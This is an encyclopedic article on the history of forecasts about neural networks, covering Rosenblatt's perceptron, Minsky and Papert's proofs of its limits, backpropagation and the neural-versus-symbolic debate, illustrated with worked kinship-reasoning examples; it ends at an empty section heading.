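# Forecasts of what neural networks could do, and the debate over combining them with symbolic methods

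## What are neural networks and symbolic systems?

A neural network is a system of simple connected units. Training on data sets the strengths of the connections, called weights. A symbolic system stores discrete symbols, such as words or numbers, and transforms them by explicit rules, as logic and ordinary computer programs do. Researchers have tried to build artificial intelligence (AI) with both kinds of system since the 1950s. People have made public forecasts of what networks would do or could never do since 1958, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described an early network, the perceptron. They have also argued over whether networks can reason alone or need symbolic methods added to them. This debate is closely tied to the forecasts, because many of the boldest forecasts of failure rested on arguments about symbols.

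### From one unit to a trained network

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and threshold θ, the output y is

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and y = 0 otherwise.

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes a network trained on two family trees. In one of them, Penelope is the mother of Victoria, who is the mother of Colin. A single unit could test whether Penelope is Colin's grandmother through Victoria. Its first input, x₁, is 1 if Penelope is Victoria's mother and 0 otherwise. Its second, x₂, is 1 if Victoria is Colin's mother and 0 otherwise. Both inputs have a weight of 1, and the threshold is 1.5. If both statements are true, the sum is 2 and the unit outputs yes. If only one is true, the sum is 1 and it outputs no. With a threshold of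 0.5, the same unit would output yes when either statement is true.

Colin has two parents, though, and a grandmother may be his father's mother. So add x₃ (Penelope is James's mother) and x₄ (James is Colin's father). The unit should now answer yes if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ and x₄ are, and no choice of weights achieves this. The two yes cases require w₁ + w₂ > θ and w₃ + w₄ > θ, so the four weights must add up to more than 2θ. But the unit must answer no when only x₁ and x₄ are 1, and again when only x₂ and x₃ are, so the same four weights must add up to 2θ at most. Three units can do what one cannot: one checks the route through Victoria, one checks the route through James, and the last answers yes if either of them does. (Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved far more general limits on perceptrons in 1969.)

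Those three units already form a small multilayer network. The most common type, as Hinton (1992) described it for lay readers, has a layer of input units, a layer of "hidden" units and a layer of output units. Backpropagation is the standard way to find the weights of a large network from examples instead of choosing them by hand. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes it as two passes. In the forward pass, the network computes its output layer by layer. The error is half the squared difference between that output and the correct one. The backward pass starts at the output layer and calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the error. The method then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats both passes.

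For this to work, the output has to change smoothly, since a hard threshold doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. Rumelhart and his colleagues therefore used a gradual curve, y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the weighted sum plus a "bias", which is the threshold with its sign reversed. For the first unit, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5, x is 0.5 and y is 0.62 when both statements are true. The correct output is 1. The error changes with x at the rate (y − 1) × y × (1 − y), or about −0.089. Both inputs are 1, so the rate is the same for each weight and for the bias. Raising all three by 0.089 increases the output to 0.68. A hidden unit has no correct output to compare with, so the procedure works backward from the units it feeds. It multiplies the rate at which the error changes with each of those units' x by the connecting weight, then adds the results to get the rate at which the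 error changes with the hidden unit's output. The procedure does not guarantee the best possible weights, but Rumelhart and his colleagues found that it rarely got stuck in bad ones.

### One small task, solved both ways

A symbolic system can settle who is whose grandparent with a handful of stored facts and one rule of this form:

grandparent(X, Z) ← mother(X, Y), mother(Y, Z)

The arrow means "if", the comma means "and", and X, Y and Z are variables that can stand for anyone. The system looks for facts that fit the right-hand side of the rule. It finds mother(Penelope, Victoria) and mother(Victoria, Colin), substitutes Penelope for X, Victoria for Y and Colin for Z, and adds grandparent(Penelope, Colin) to its store. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, describe the general procedure, called forward chaining, in which the system applies every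 rule to every fact, adds whatever follows, and repeats until nothing new appears. The store records mothers and fathers separately, so the full definition of a grandparent needs four such rules, one for each combination of mother and father. The same rules work for any names and for a family of any size.

A person can write the rules, or a program can learn them from examples. *ANDRE* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from data, describes a program that receives mother and father facts along with labelled examples of grandparents, and arrives at exactly those four rules. So both approaches can learn, but a symbolic system produces rules that anyone can read and check, while a neural network produces a table of weights.

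Hinton's network learned family relationships from examples, without being given any rules. It had one input unit for each of 24 people in two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, and one for each of 12 relations. To ask for Colin's aunts, the experimenter switched on "Colin" and "has-aunt", and the correct response was activity in the output units for Margaret and Jennifer. The trees contain 104 such facts. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of them, the network answered all 100 correctly. Of the four facts Hinton had held back, it got all four right in one run and three in another. One hidden unit had come to represent a person's generation and another the branch of the family, although the input specified neither.

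"Grandparent" was not among the 12 relations. To add it, a builder would need a thirteenth relation unit and labelled examples, and the two trees contain only sixteen. To add a person, the builder would need new input and output units and more training, whereas the rule works for a new person as soon as someone enters that person's parents.

In *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, Quinlan (1990) ran a symbolic rule learner on the same trees. It got 78 of 80 held-out cases right, while the network got 7 of 8. Eight cases are too few to rank the two methods, and the ways they fail are more informative.

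A symbolic system can give wrong answers when its facts are incomplete. Quinlan's program, like most databases, usually works on the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact missing from the store as false. If a clerk forgets to enter Victoria as Colin's mother, the system will wrongly report that Penelope is not Colin's grandmother, without marking the answer as uncertain. Rules also have exceptions that their author did not think of. If Ann and Ben are siblings and Carl is Ben's father, it seems to follow that Carl is Ann's father, but this may not be true if Ann and Ben are half-siblings. *Less but Sufficient* (2026), a study of kinship questions, treats chains through step-relatives and in-laws as ambiguous for a similar reason, since those relationships do not settle the answer. Symbolic systems also need clean symbols as input. Evans and Grefenstette point out that traditional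 rule learners cannot start from raw pixels, and that even a few mislabelled examples can keep them from finding the intended rule.

Neural networks handle noise and raw images well, but they need many more examples than symbolic systems do, and what they learn may not carry over to larger problems. Evans and Grefenstette report that a network that has learned to add 10-digit numbers may manage 20 digits but deteriorate at 100. *Neural Logic Machines* (2019) reports a similar problem with family trees. Every system was trained on families of 20 people and tested on families of up to 100. Two systems with logic built into their design reached 100% accuracy, but a plain neural network did not. These results come from small networks trained on one narrow task, and most people no longer encounter neural networks in that form.

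### Language models, reasoning models and tools

A language model is a large neural network trained to predict text. Given some words, it computes which fragment of text is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. A user can therefore ask the grandparent question in plain English, with no relation units and no special training. *Reason Popper-ly* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes chain-of-thought prompting, a common technique in which the model writes intermediate steps before its answer ("Victoria is Penelope's daughter, Colin is Victoria's son, so …"). A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out such steps.

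*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark, or standard test, made of short stories about invented families. A system must find the facts in each story and then chain them together. The best text-reading network of the time got 67% of the short, clean stories right, while a network given the same facts as a graph got all of them right. Both got worse as the chains grew longer. Most of the gap came from difficulty with reading, since the text-based networks nearly caught up when the test stories reused the wording of the training stories.

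By September 2026, neural networks were close to solving kinship puzzles that used familiar words and short chains of relations. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, gave four current models 500 such puzzles, and the strongest at answering directly, Qwen3.8-Max, got 98.4% right. Pashby then replaced words such as "parent" and "sibling" with invented ones such as "nuk" and "wug", defining each in the prompt. This change would not affect a symbolic system, but Qwen3.8-Max's score dropped to 93.0%, and that of a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, fell from 98.2% to 86.2%. When the smaller model could write out its reasoning before answering, it scored above 99% on both versions. Its weakness was real but depended on how it answered, so testing only direct answers would have understated what it could do.

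Language models still make more mistakes when a problem is long or includes irrelevant facts. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025) compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with two ordinary language models on questions about family trees. DeepSeek-R1 did better on trees of 10 and 20 people, but at 40 people all three models scored zero on identifying grandsons. That result is old by the standards of the field. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) asked a language model with 7 billion weights whether one person was another's ancestor, and its accuracy fell to 44% when the relevant facts were among 1,000 statements. This model is small by current standards, and it worked alone.

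A language model can pass part of a task to another program, such as a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter, and continue from the result. This is called tool use. *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a November 2025 overview in Scientific American, gives the example of a model that turns a question into Python code, has the code run, and puts the result into words. For the grandparent task, the model would write the facts and the rule as a short program, and the interpreter would apply the rule without error.

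Chen and Ma tested this division of labour on CLUTRR stories, with the language model extracting the facts and a program chaining them. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the combined system got 93% right on chains of two or three steps and 70% on chains of eight to ten, compared with 89% and 60% for GPT-5.4 alone. Chen and Ma trace the combined system's failures mainly to the extraction. Symbolic systems have long needed clean input, and here they depend on the language model to supply it. A system that combines a neural network with symbolic components is called neurosymbolic, although researchers disagree about how much the two must be combined for the term to apply.

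### Four kinds of forecast

Forecasts about neural networks take four main forms, and they do not come true or fail in the same way.

| Form of the forecast | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| "This method can never do X" | A proof that covers the method; without one, the claim has only survived so far | One system built by that method does X |
| "X will come by year Y" | X arrives in or before Y | Y ends without X |
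| "X will come only if method Z is added" | X arrives with Z, while serious attempts without Z keep failing | X arrives without Z |
| "This benchmark will stand at N" | On the named date the best score lies within the stated margin of N | The score lies outside the margin, above or below |

Claims of impossibility are the easiest to refute and the hardest to confirm, and they depend on how broadly "this method" is defined. The proof above that one unit cannot check both of Colin's parents is correct, but it does not apply to networks with a hidden layer. It would be a mistake to forecast from it that neural networks cannot recognise a grandmother.

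A forecast that X will happen by year Y can be checked only if two people who disagree would both recognise X when it happened. "A program will answer 95% of the CLUTRR stories" is specific enough for this, but "machines will understand family relations" is not. A forecast that X will not happen before year Y is wrong if X happens earlier. Many careful forecasters give a probability instead of a yes or no, and a single outcome is then weak evidence of how good the forecast was. Events given a 20% chance should happen about one time in five, so it takes many such forecasts to judge a forecaster.

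Forecasts that neural networks will not do something without some addition, Z, cause the most disputes. If a language model solves a problem by writing and running a Python program, one side can say it succeeded without symbolic methods because the network wrote the program, while the other can say it relied on them because the program did the reasoning. A forecaster who has not said beforehand what counts as Z can claim to have been right either way. Even an undisputed success with Z shows only that Z was enough. Showing that Z was necessary requires evidence that good attempts without it kept failing.

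Benchmark scores depend on the test conditions. GPT-5.4 scores 89% or 60% on CLUTRR depending on the length of the chains, and the best reasoning model in Mohsenvand's comparison of results from the stories' text scores 73.2%. A forecast that "CLUTRR will stand at 75%" could be right or clearly wrong on the same day unless it specifies the test version and whether the model may use tools.

Many forecasts about "AI" written before about 1990 were about symbolic systems rather than neural networks. Scientific American called symbolic systems "an early front-runner", and networks overtook them only in the early 2010s. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who were writing symbolic programs, expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. They were wrong, but their forecast is not evidence that people expected too much of networks. Sceptics of "AI" in those decades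 were often criticising hand-written rules too, and even correct criticisms of those rules may not apply to a machine that learns from examples.

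## What was predicted of the perceptron, and what was proved about it?

The perceptron began as a theory of the brain. In *The Perceptron*, a paper for psychologists, Rosenblatt (1958) asked how living things sense information, in what form they store it, and how the stored information influences what they recognise and do. He thought only the first question had much of an answer yet. For the other two, he proposed a network with largely random wiring that would store memories as connection strengths spread over many units. He doubted that brains keep each item in its own location, as a digital computer does.

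### The Mark I

A team at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, built the first such machine, the Mark I, in the late 1950s with funding from the US Navy's Office of Naval Research (ONR). *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved, describes the machine in detail. Its "retina" was a grid of 20 × 20 photocells. Wires ran from the grid, mostly at random, to 512 "association units", each of which took up to 40 wires and fired if its total input reached a threshold. The association units fed eight response units, which gave the answer, and only the weights on these last connections could change. Each adjustable weight was a variable resistor with its own small motor, and the machine filled a room. Rosenblatt called the motors and the wiring "intolerable solutions for very large systems".

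To train a response unit, someone shows the machine a picture and checks the answer. If the unit wrongly answers no, the trainer adds a small fixed amount to the weight of every active input. If it wrongly answers yes, the trainer subtracts that amount. Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights of 0.2 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.6, and it should answer yes only when both inputs are active. With both active the sum is 0.5, so it wrongly answers no. Adding 0.2 to each weight gives 0.4 and 0.5, and the sum is now 0.9. Either input alone still falls short of 0.6, so one correction was enough. (The full rule adjusts the threshold too.)

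Rosenblatt's convergence theorem of 1960 guarantees that this procedure will find weights that solve the task after a finite number of corrections, from any starting weights, if such weights exist. Most of the later argument was about whether they exist for a given task. Marvin Minsky, a founder of symbolic AI and later the perceptron's best-known critic, admitted that he did not believe the theorem at first and came to admire Rosenblatt for it.

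### What Rosenblatt, the Navy and the press said in 1958

Rosenblatt and Marshall Yovits of ONR presented the project to reporters in Washington in July 1958, before the Mark I existed. They showed a simulation on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704, a two-million-dollar computer. The program received squares at random positions on the left or right of a field and had to report the side. Rosenblatt said it had learned the difference after 30 to 40 squares, and it answered correctly in 97 of 100 trials. Olazaran points out that the program could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both shapes had appeared at random on both sides.

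The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A second Times article credited Rosenblatt with predicting that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names, and read print and handwriting. According to the article, translating speech instantly into another language would take only one more step, which Rosenblatt called difficult. The New Yorker called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain.

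In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and complained of a Tulsa newspaper headline about a Frankenstein monster. He also blamed the lack of mathematical rigour in his early reports for the hostility that followed.

Rosenblatt shared the optimism found in the press. In the laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) told readers that they were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". A January 1957 report had already included forecasts that such devices would eventually form concepts, translate languages and collate military intelligence. The predictions of reproduction and consciousness reached the public as the Navy's expectations, but the forecasts about faces, handwriting and translation were consistent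 with what Rosenblatt was writing under his own name.

None of these forecasts gave a date. Neural networks now recognise faces, read handwriting and translate speech, but this took decades and networks with many trained layers, so the claim of "one more step" was badly wrong. The claim about human training was wrong from the start, because the Mark I learned only when a trainer corrected it.

Perceptrons of the time had more modest but still respectable abilities. In experiments that Rosenblatt published in 1960, a perceptron with 1,000 association units learned to tell the letter X from the letter E without error after only 20 training images, in which the letters were shifted and tilted by up to 30 degrees. When the letters could appear at any angle, accuracy was 90% after 60 images. Accuracy was a little over 80% on E and F, which share most of their strokes, even though those letters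 were shifted but not rotated.

### The limits Rosenblatt listed

E and F were hard for a perceptron because it classifies pictures by overlap. It treats two pictures as similar if they light up nearly the same photocells, whatever their shapes. If it learns to respond to a square on the left of the retina, it will not transfer that response to the same square on the right. Rosenblatt said so in 1958 and again in 1962, when he called the ability to make such a transfer "pure generalization" and stated that the simplest perceptrons lacked it.

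The 1962 book also describes other faults, which Olazaran collects. Every whole scene needed its own set of association units, so a perceptron for a complicated environment would have to be enormous. Learning took too long and depended too heavily on the trainer. Perceptrons also could not pick an object out from its background, or recognise a relation such as "the object to the left of the square". Rosenblatt had already discussed relations as something the perceptron handled badly in his 1958 paper. That discussion is on the same pages where he asks where the perceptron's capabilities "actually stop", a line that reads like a boast on its own.

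Rosenblatt ended the book with fifteen open problems, including how to efficiently train the connections before the last layer. He thought most of them were a matter of finishing existing work, but he called separating figure from ground and forming abstract concepts the "most baffling impediments" to progress. Critics later cited the same difficulties in their arguments.

### Exclusive-or in four inequalities

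Minsky and Rosenblatt had gone to the same high school, and they argued in public at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In a 1961 survey of AI, Minsky wrote that randomly wired perceptrons "can probably never achieve" recognition of figures with two separate parts. He did not yet have a proof of this forecast. From about 1963 he worked on the proofs with Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had just arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and they published them in 1969 as *Perceptrons*.

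The best-known example of a perceptron's limits is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. To compute it, a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ must satisfy four conditions:

1. Neither input on, answer no: 0 ≤ θ
2. Only the first on, answer yes: w₁ > θ
3. Only the second on, answer yes: w₂ > θ
4. Both on, answer no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. By the first condition, θ is not negative, so 2θ ≥ θ and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

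Adding one hidden unit removes the difficulty. The hidden unit takes both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both are on. The output unit also takes both inputs with weights of 1, takes the hidden unit with a weight of −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | Hidden unit | Sum at the output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
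| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | no |

People in the field knew this well before 1969. J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to make the point in a 1961 review, published in the same journal volume as Minsky's survey. Hawkins added that networks with intermediate layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found general criteria for training those layers.

### Order, parity and connectedness

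The Mark I might also have been able to compute exclusive-or. Its association units sat between the retina and the trained weights, and if one of them happened to be wired to both relevant photocells, it could do the hidden unit's job. A perceptron with unlimited association units, each connected to the whole retina, can answer any yes-or-no question about a picture, because it can have one unit for each possible picture. But a retina of 400 points has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible pictures, so nobody could build that machine. Minsky and Papert therefore asked what a perceptron can do if each association unit is connected to only a small part of the retina.

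A "predicate" is a yes-or-no question about the picture. Its order is the smallest number k for which some perceptron whose association units each look at no more than k points can answer the question correctly for every picture. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, a guide to the book's mathematics, writes exclusive-or as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The last term needs a unit that looks at two points, and the four inequalities show that such a unit is necessary, so the order is 2. It matters whether a predicate's order stays fixed as the retina grows, because if it does, small local units are enough for a retina of any size.

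Parity, the question of whether the number of lit points is odd, has an order equal to the number of points in the whole retina. The proof has three steps. First, if no association unit looks at more than k points, each unit can be replaced by simpler ones, each of which fires when every point in some set of at most k points is lit. Second, parity depends on how many points are lit and not on which ones, so the weights can be averaged over all rearrangements of the retina without changing any answer. The weighted sum is then a polynomial of degree at most k in t, the number of lit points. Third, the answer has to flip each time t goes up by one, so on a retina of n points the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k must be at least n, which means some unit has to look at every point.

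With three points, each single point can have a weight of 1, each pair a weight of −2 and the full set a weight of 4. One lit point then gives 1, two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and three give 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. The weights double in size at each step. Minsky and Papert proved that if every "yes" sum has to be at least 1 and every "no" sum at most 0, the largest weight for n points must be at least 2ⁿ⁻¹. For the Mark I's 400 photocells that is more than 10¹²⁰, which no motor-driven resistor could represent. In any case, the machine's association units had at most 40 wires each.

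Connectedness, or whether all the lit points form a single figure, is closer to what an eye has to do. Suppose each association unit receives input from only a small patch of the retina, and the image contains three long horizontal lines, one above another. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If both strokes go up or both go down, one of the outer lines is left unconnected, so the figure is connected only if one stroke goes up and the other goes down.

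Let s be the perceptron's sum when both strokes go up. Moving the left stroke down affects only the units near the left end and changes the sum by a. Moving the right stroke down changes it by b. No unit receives input from both ends, so moving both strokes changes the sum by a + b. The perceptron must therefore satisfy s ≤ θ, s + a > θ, s + b > θ and s + a + b ≤ θ. These are the four inequalities for exclusive-or, with a and b as the weights and θ − s as the threshold, and no values satisfy all four.

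Even if units can look at scattered points instead of a patch, they must look at more points as the retina grows to tell whether a figure is connected. Liu goes through a proof that this number, the order of connectedness, grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points on the retina. The proof uses a grid with 2m + 1 rows, each 4m² points wide, in which every odd row is fully lit. The figure is connected only if each of the m rows in between contains at least one lit point, and an argument from polynomials, like the one for parity, shows that checking this requires units that look at m or more points. For a 100 × 100 retina with its opposite edges joined, Minsky and Papert put the requirement at "many hundreds of points".

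Some of their results were positive. Recognizing a picture that consists of one horizontal line across the retina requires only order 2, and recognizing one that consists of the outline of a complete circle requires order 4. But if the picture may also contain other things, the order required to recognize the line grows without limit. Rosenblatt had already encountered this difficulty, known as the problem of figure and ground.

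An ordinary computer program can easily check connectedness by working through the picture step by step. Minsky and Papert designed one that needs to remember only two locations at a time, and they treated the contrast as an argument against perceptrons. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, answered in a 1970 review that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two patterns, one connected and one not, and most readers have to trace them to tell which is which. Block's reply is a fair defense of the perceptron as a brain model, but a weaker defense of it as a machine that was supposed to read handwriting, since people constantly tell where one object ends and another begins.

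### The judgement that more layers would be "sterile"

Minsky and Papert proved these results for machines with one trained layer. They wrote very little about machines with several, and what they wrote was opinion. They saw "no reason to suppose" that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to the many-layered version. They considered it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for such machines, or a deep reason why there could be none. Olazaran regards these qualifications as an insurance policy against later developments.

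The book's pessimistic forecast about multilayer networks was wrong. Backpropagation was training such networks by 1986, and today's language models are multilayer networks. The narrower worry about the lack of a learning guarantee was sounder, since backpropagation has no guarantee like the one Rosenblatt proved for a single layer. Minsky and Papert had treated such a theorem as the goal, but multilayer networks turned out to work without one. Minsky and Papert remained pessimistic in the expanded edition of 1988.

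Minsky and Papert had been blunter in a 1971 MIT Project MAC report meant for funding agencies. They wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about machines with a hidden layer of threshold units, but that they believed such a machine "can do little more than can a low order perceptron". Parity counts against that belief. A machine can compute it with one hidden unit per retina point, if every unit looks at the whole retina. The first unit fires if at least one point is lit, the second if at least two are, and so on. With output weights of 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the sum is 1 when the number of lit points is odd and 0 when it is even. For the Mark I's retina this takes 400 hidden units and no weight larger than 1, instead of a weight of 10¹²⁰. This construction does not show how to find such weights by training, which was the problem that mattered in 1971.

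Block made the opposite forecast in his review. He wrote that Rosenblatt's group had only ever thought of the simple perceptron as a "temporary handhold", and that the capabilities of perceptrons with more layers and with feedback were "still mostly unexplored". He was right about that, but he had no method for training these perceptrons either, and he conceded that no existing perceptron could compete with a mouse.

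### Did the book kill the field?

Two of the three main American groups working on neural networks had given up about three years before *Perceptrons* came out, according to Olazaran's interviews. These dates do not fit well with the popular account, in which Rosenblatt promised too much, the book exposed him, and money and people then moved to symbolic AI. Minsky encouraged that account when he told The New Yorker in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

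One of them was at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, where Charles Rosen and colleagues had built Minos, a machine with 6,600 adjustable weights, on an Army contract. Its recorded results were modest. In one test it had to sort 75 map symbols into 15 categories. When the slide projector broke after 75 passes through the set, Minos was still making about five errors per pass on the symbols it was training on. It had a second layer of connections, but their weights were fixed. Nils Nilsson, a member of the group, tried to train more than one layer but told Olazaran that he had not made much progress. Rosen said of the same problem, "That was most critical. Everybody was aware of that problem." The group was already turning to symbolic AI when the Army contract ended in January 1966. It hired Bertram Raphael, a student of Minsky's, to teach it the programming language LISP, and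 later built a mobile robot called Shakey.

The second group was Bernard Widrow's at Stanford University. Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had developed their own training rule for a single layer at about the same time as Rosenblatt. For networks with two trained layers, they had only procedures that sometimes worked in small experiments. Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". The single-layer rule, meanwhile, did very well elsewhere. It could train an antenna to reject a jamming signal, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used it to cancel echoes on long-distance telephone lines. Widrow's group moved to this kind of work around 1965 or 1966. By the time of the interview, even the cheapest modems contained what Widrow called a neural net with one neuron, a use that nobody at the 1958 press conference had forecast.

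Funding had also shifted before *Perceptrons* appeared. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) provided about three quarters of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964, and concentrated it on a few centres of symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff of ONR said his office's grants were $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions. He said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. Rosenblatt continued his work with a perceptron called Tobermory, which was supposed to see, hear and speak. Congress then attached the Mansfield amendment to the 1970 defence budget, requiring military research to have a direct military use, and according to a Cornell colleague the rest of Rosenblatt's grants "melted like summer snow". Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

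Minsky, however, had been arguing against perceptrons in print and in person since about 1960, and the researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that many of the book's arguments were familiar, and had done damage, by the middle of the decade. Minsky had also been a consultant to the SRI group, and Rosen, who gave the technical reason for leaving, also said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Papert wrote in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind the research, and that it was partly meant to stop money and effort going into misguided applications of networks. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on networks as a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from both Minsky and Papert.

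All of these people had a stake in the matter, and most were looking back over twenty years or more. Olazaran is also committed to a school of sociology which holds that the technical merits of the two sides cannot explain how a scientific dispute ends, and his thesis presents the defeat of the networks mainly as a failure to win allies. His own interviews leave more room for the technical explanation than the thesis does. Widrow and the SRI group describe the same obstacle, and Widrow left for signal processing, a field in which Minsky had no say. Lobbying may well have made money harder to find, but nobody had a working method for training two layers, which would have been a strong reason to stay.

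*Perceptrons* probably did more to keep researchers from returning to neural networks than to drive them away. Readers took its theorems about networks with one trained layer as a judgment on neural networks in general, which Papert later blamed on the culture of AI. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon listed "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" among the evidence that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. But a few researchers did pursue a competing approach by working on networks during the 1970s, mostly away from the main centres of AI. They included Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan.

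## Did the 1988 predictions about multilayer networks hold?

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented backpropagation in 1986 as an answer to *Perceptrons*. They reported that in practice it "leads to solutions in virtually every case" and called Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer machines misplaced. The number of researchers working on neural networks rose from about 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 with an expanded edition of their book, which added a prologue and an epilogue to the old text.

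Minsky and Papert argued that backpropagation is only a particular way to calculate a slope. Following a slope, or "hill-climbing", was an old method. They wrote that everybody in the early years of cybernetics had understood that it worked on easy problems but usually became impractical on large ones, and they saw little sign that this had changed. They expected training to get stuck as networks grew, and the noise from learning on samples of the data to drown out the signal. They also expected different tasks to interfere with one another in a single uniform network, and thought the small demonstrations of the 1980s were a poor guide to problems of realistic size.

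### Getting stuck in local minima

Training of this kind, called gradient descent, makes small changes to a system's settings that each reduce its error. It may stop at a local minimum, where no small change helps, even if very different settings would work much better. Minsky (1988), in *ONR Final Report 1988*, a report to the Navy office that had once funded Rosenblatt, pointed out that no method that looks only at nearby settings can rule this out. Random jumps to other settings may help a system that still performs poorly, but Minsky thought they would help a good one less, since most jumps undo what it has learned.

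Theory seemed to support the worry. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training even a three-unit network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every possible set of examples, although fast methods exist for training a single unit.

Large networks rarely get stuck in bad local minima, and part of the reason is geometric. At a point where the error surface is flat, training is trapped only if the surface curves upward in every direction. This can easily happen with two weights. With 1,000 weights, if each direction were independently as likely to curve up as down, the chance that all of them curve up would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Real error surfaces don't curve at random like this, but in 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues found a pattern in small networks that fitted the general picture. The flat points they located generally had more directions leading down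 when the error was higher.

Large networks also have more weights than they need, so many different settings of those weights fit the training data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave 50,000 pictures random labels and trained a standard image network on them. Gradient descent still reached zero error, although the network could only memorise the labels. Minsky had conjectured that when a network gets stuck, it should help to duplicate its important hidden units and change one of each pair. Engineers got a similar benefit by making the network larger from the start.

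Training did stall in deep networks in the 1990s, but mostly for another reason. At each layer, the backward pass multiplies the error signal by the slope of a unit's curve, which is never more than 1/4. After ten layers, the signal can shrink to less than a millionth of its original size, unless large weights make up for it. Minsky and Papert were right to expect trouble with larger networks, but researchers later fixed this problem with units whose slope is 1 when they are active, better starting weights and shortcuts between layers.

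### Noise from sampling

To find the exact slope, a program has to run through every example before it changes any weight. That was easy for exclusive-or, which has four possible inputs. For a large problem, it has to estimate the slope from a sample, which covers a smaller share of the examples as the problem grows. Minsky and Papert feared that the error in this estimate would hide the slope.

The noise in an average depends on the sample size and how much the examples vary, and hardly at all on how many examples were left out. A hundred examples give about as good an estimate for a billion similar cases as for a million. The noise also partly cancels over many steps. Suppose each small step moves a weight by 1 in the right direction, plus a random error of about 10. After 10,000 steps, the useful movement adds up to 10,000, while the random errors add up to only about 1,000.

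OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from 300 billion fragments of text and used about 3.2 million of them for each training step, or roughly one in 94,000. Harder tasks need larger samples. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2018 that the useful sample size grew during training, reaching millions for a system that played the computer game Dota 2. Sampling noise has therefore increased the computation that training needs without preventing it from working, at least on the kinds of data people usually care about.

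### Tasks that interfere with each other

All the tasks a network learns share its weights, so a change that improves one may damage another. Minsky compared this to a gene whose product comes to serve both the heart and the brain. Any later change that helps one organ will probably harm the other, and evolution gets stuck. He expected such interference to worsen as networks grew, and wrote that they are good at connecting things but "not so good at keeping them separate". He added that enthusiasts would disagree and that "only the future will tell".

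Tasks do interfere with each other in neural networks. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add one to a number and then to add two, and learning the second task erased most of what it had learned from the first. Developers today largely avoid this by mixing the tasks during training. Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook tested something closer to Minsky's forecast in 2019, when they trained language models on up to 100 languages. At a fixed size, adding languages eventually made the model worse at each of them, but a larger model recovered some of the loss. Interference became milder with size, the opposite of what Minsky expected. One likely reason is that a larger network has more independent directions in which to store information.

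Minsky also expected networks to have great difficulty with step-by-step tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture, because these require a memory that keeps very similar things apart. This was a better forecast. Reasoning models handle many such tasks by writing down intermediate results, which keeps those results separate, much as Minsky thought necessary.

### From toy problems to large ones

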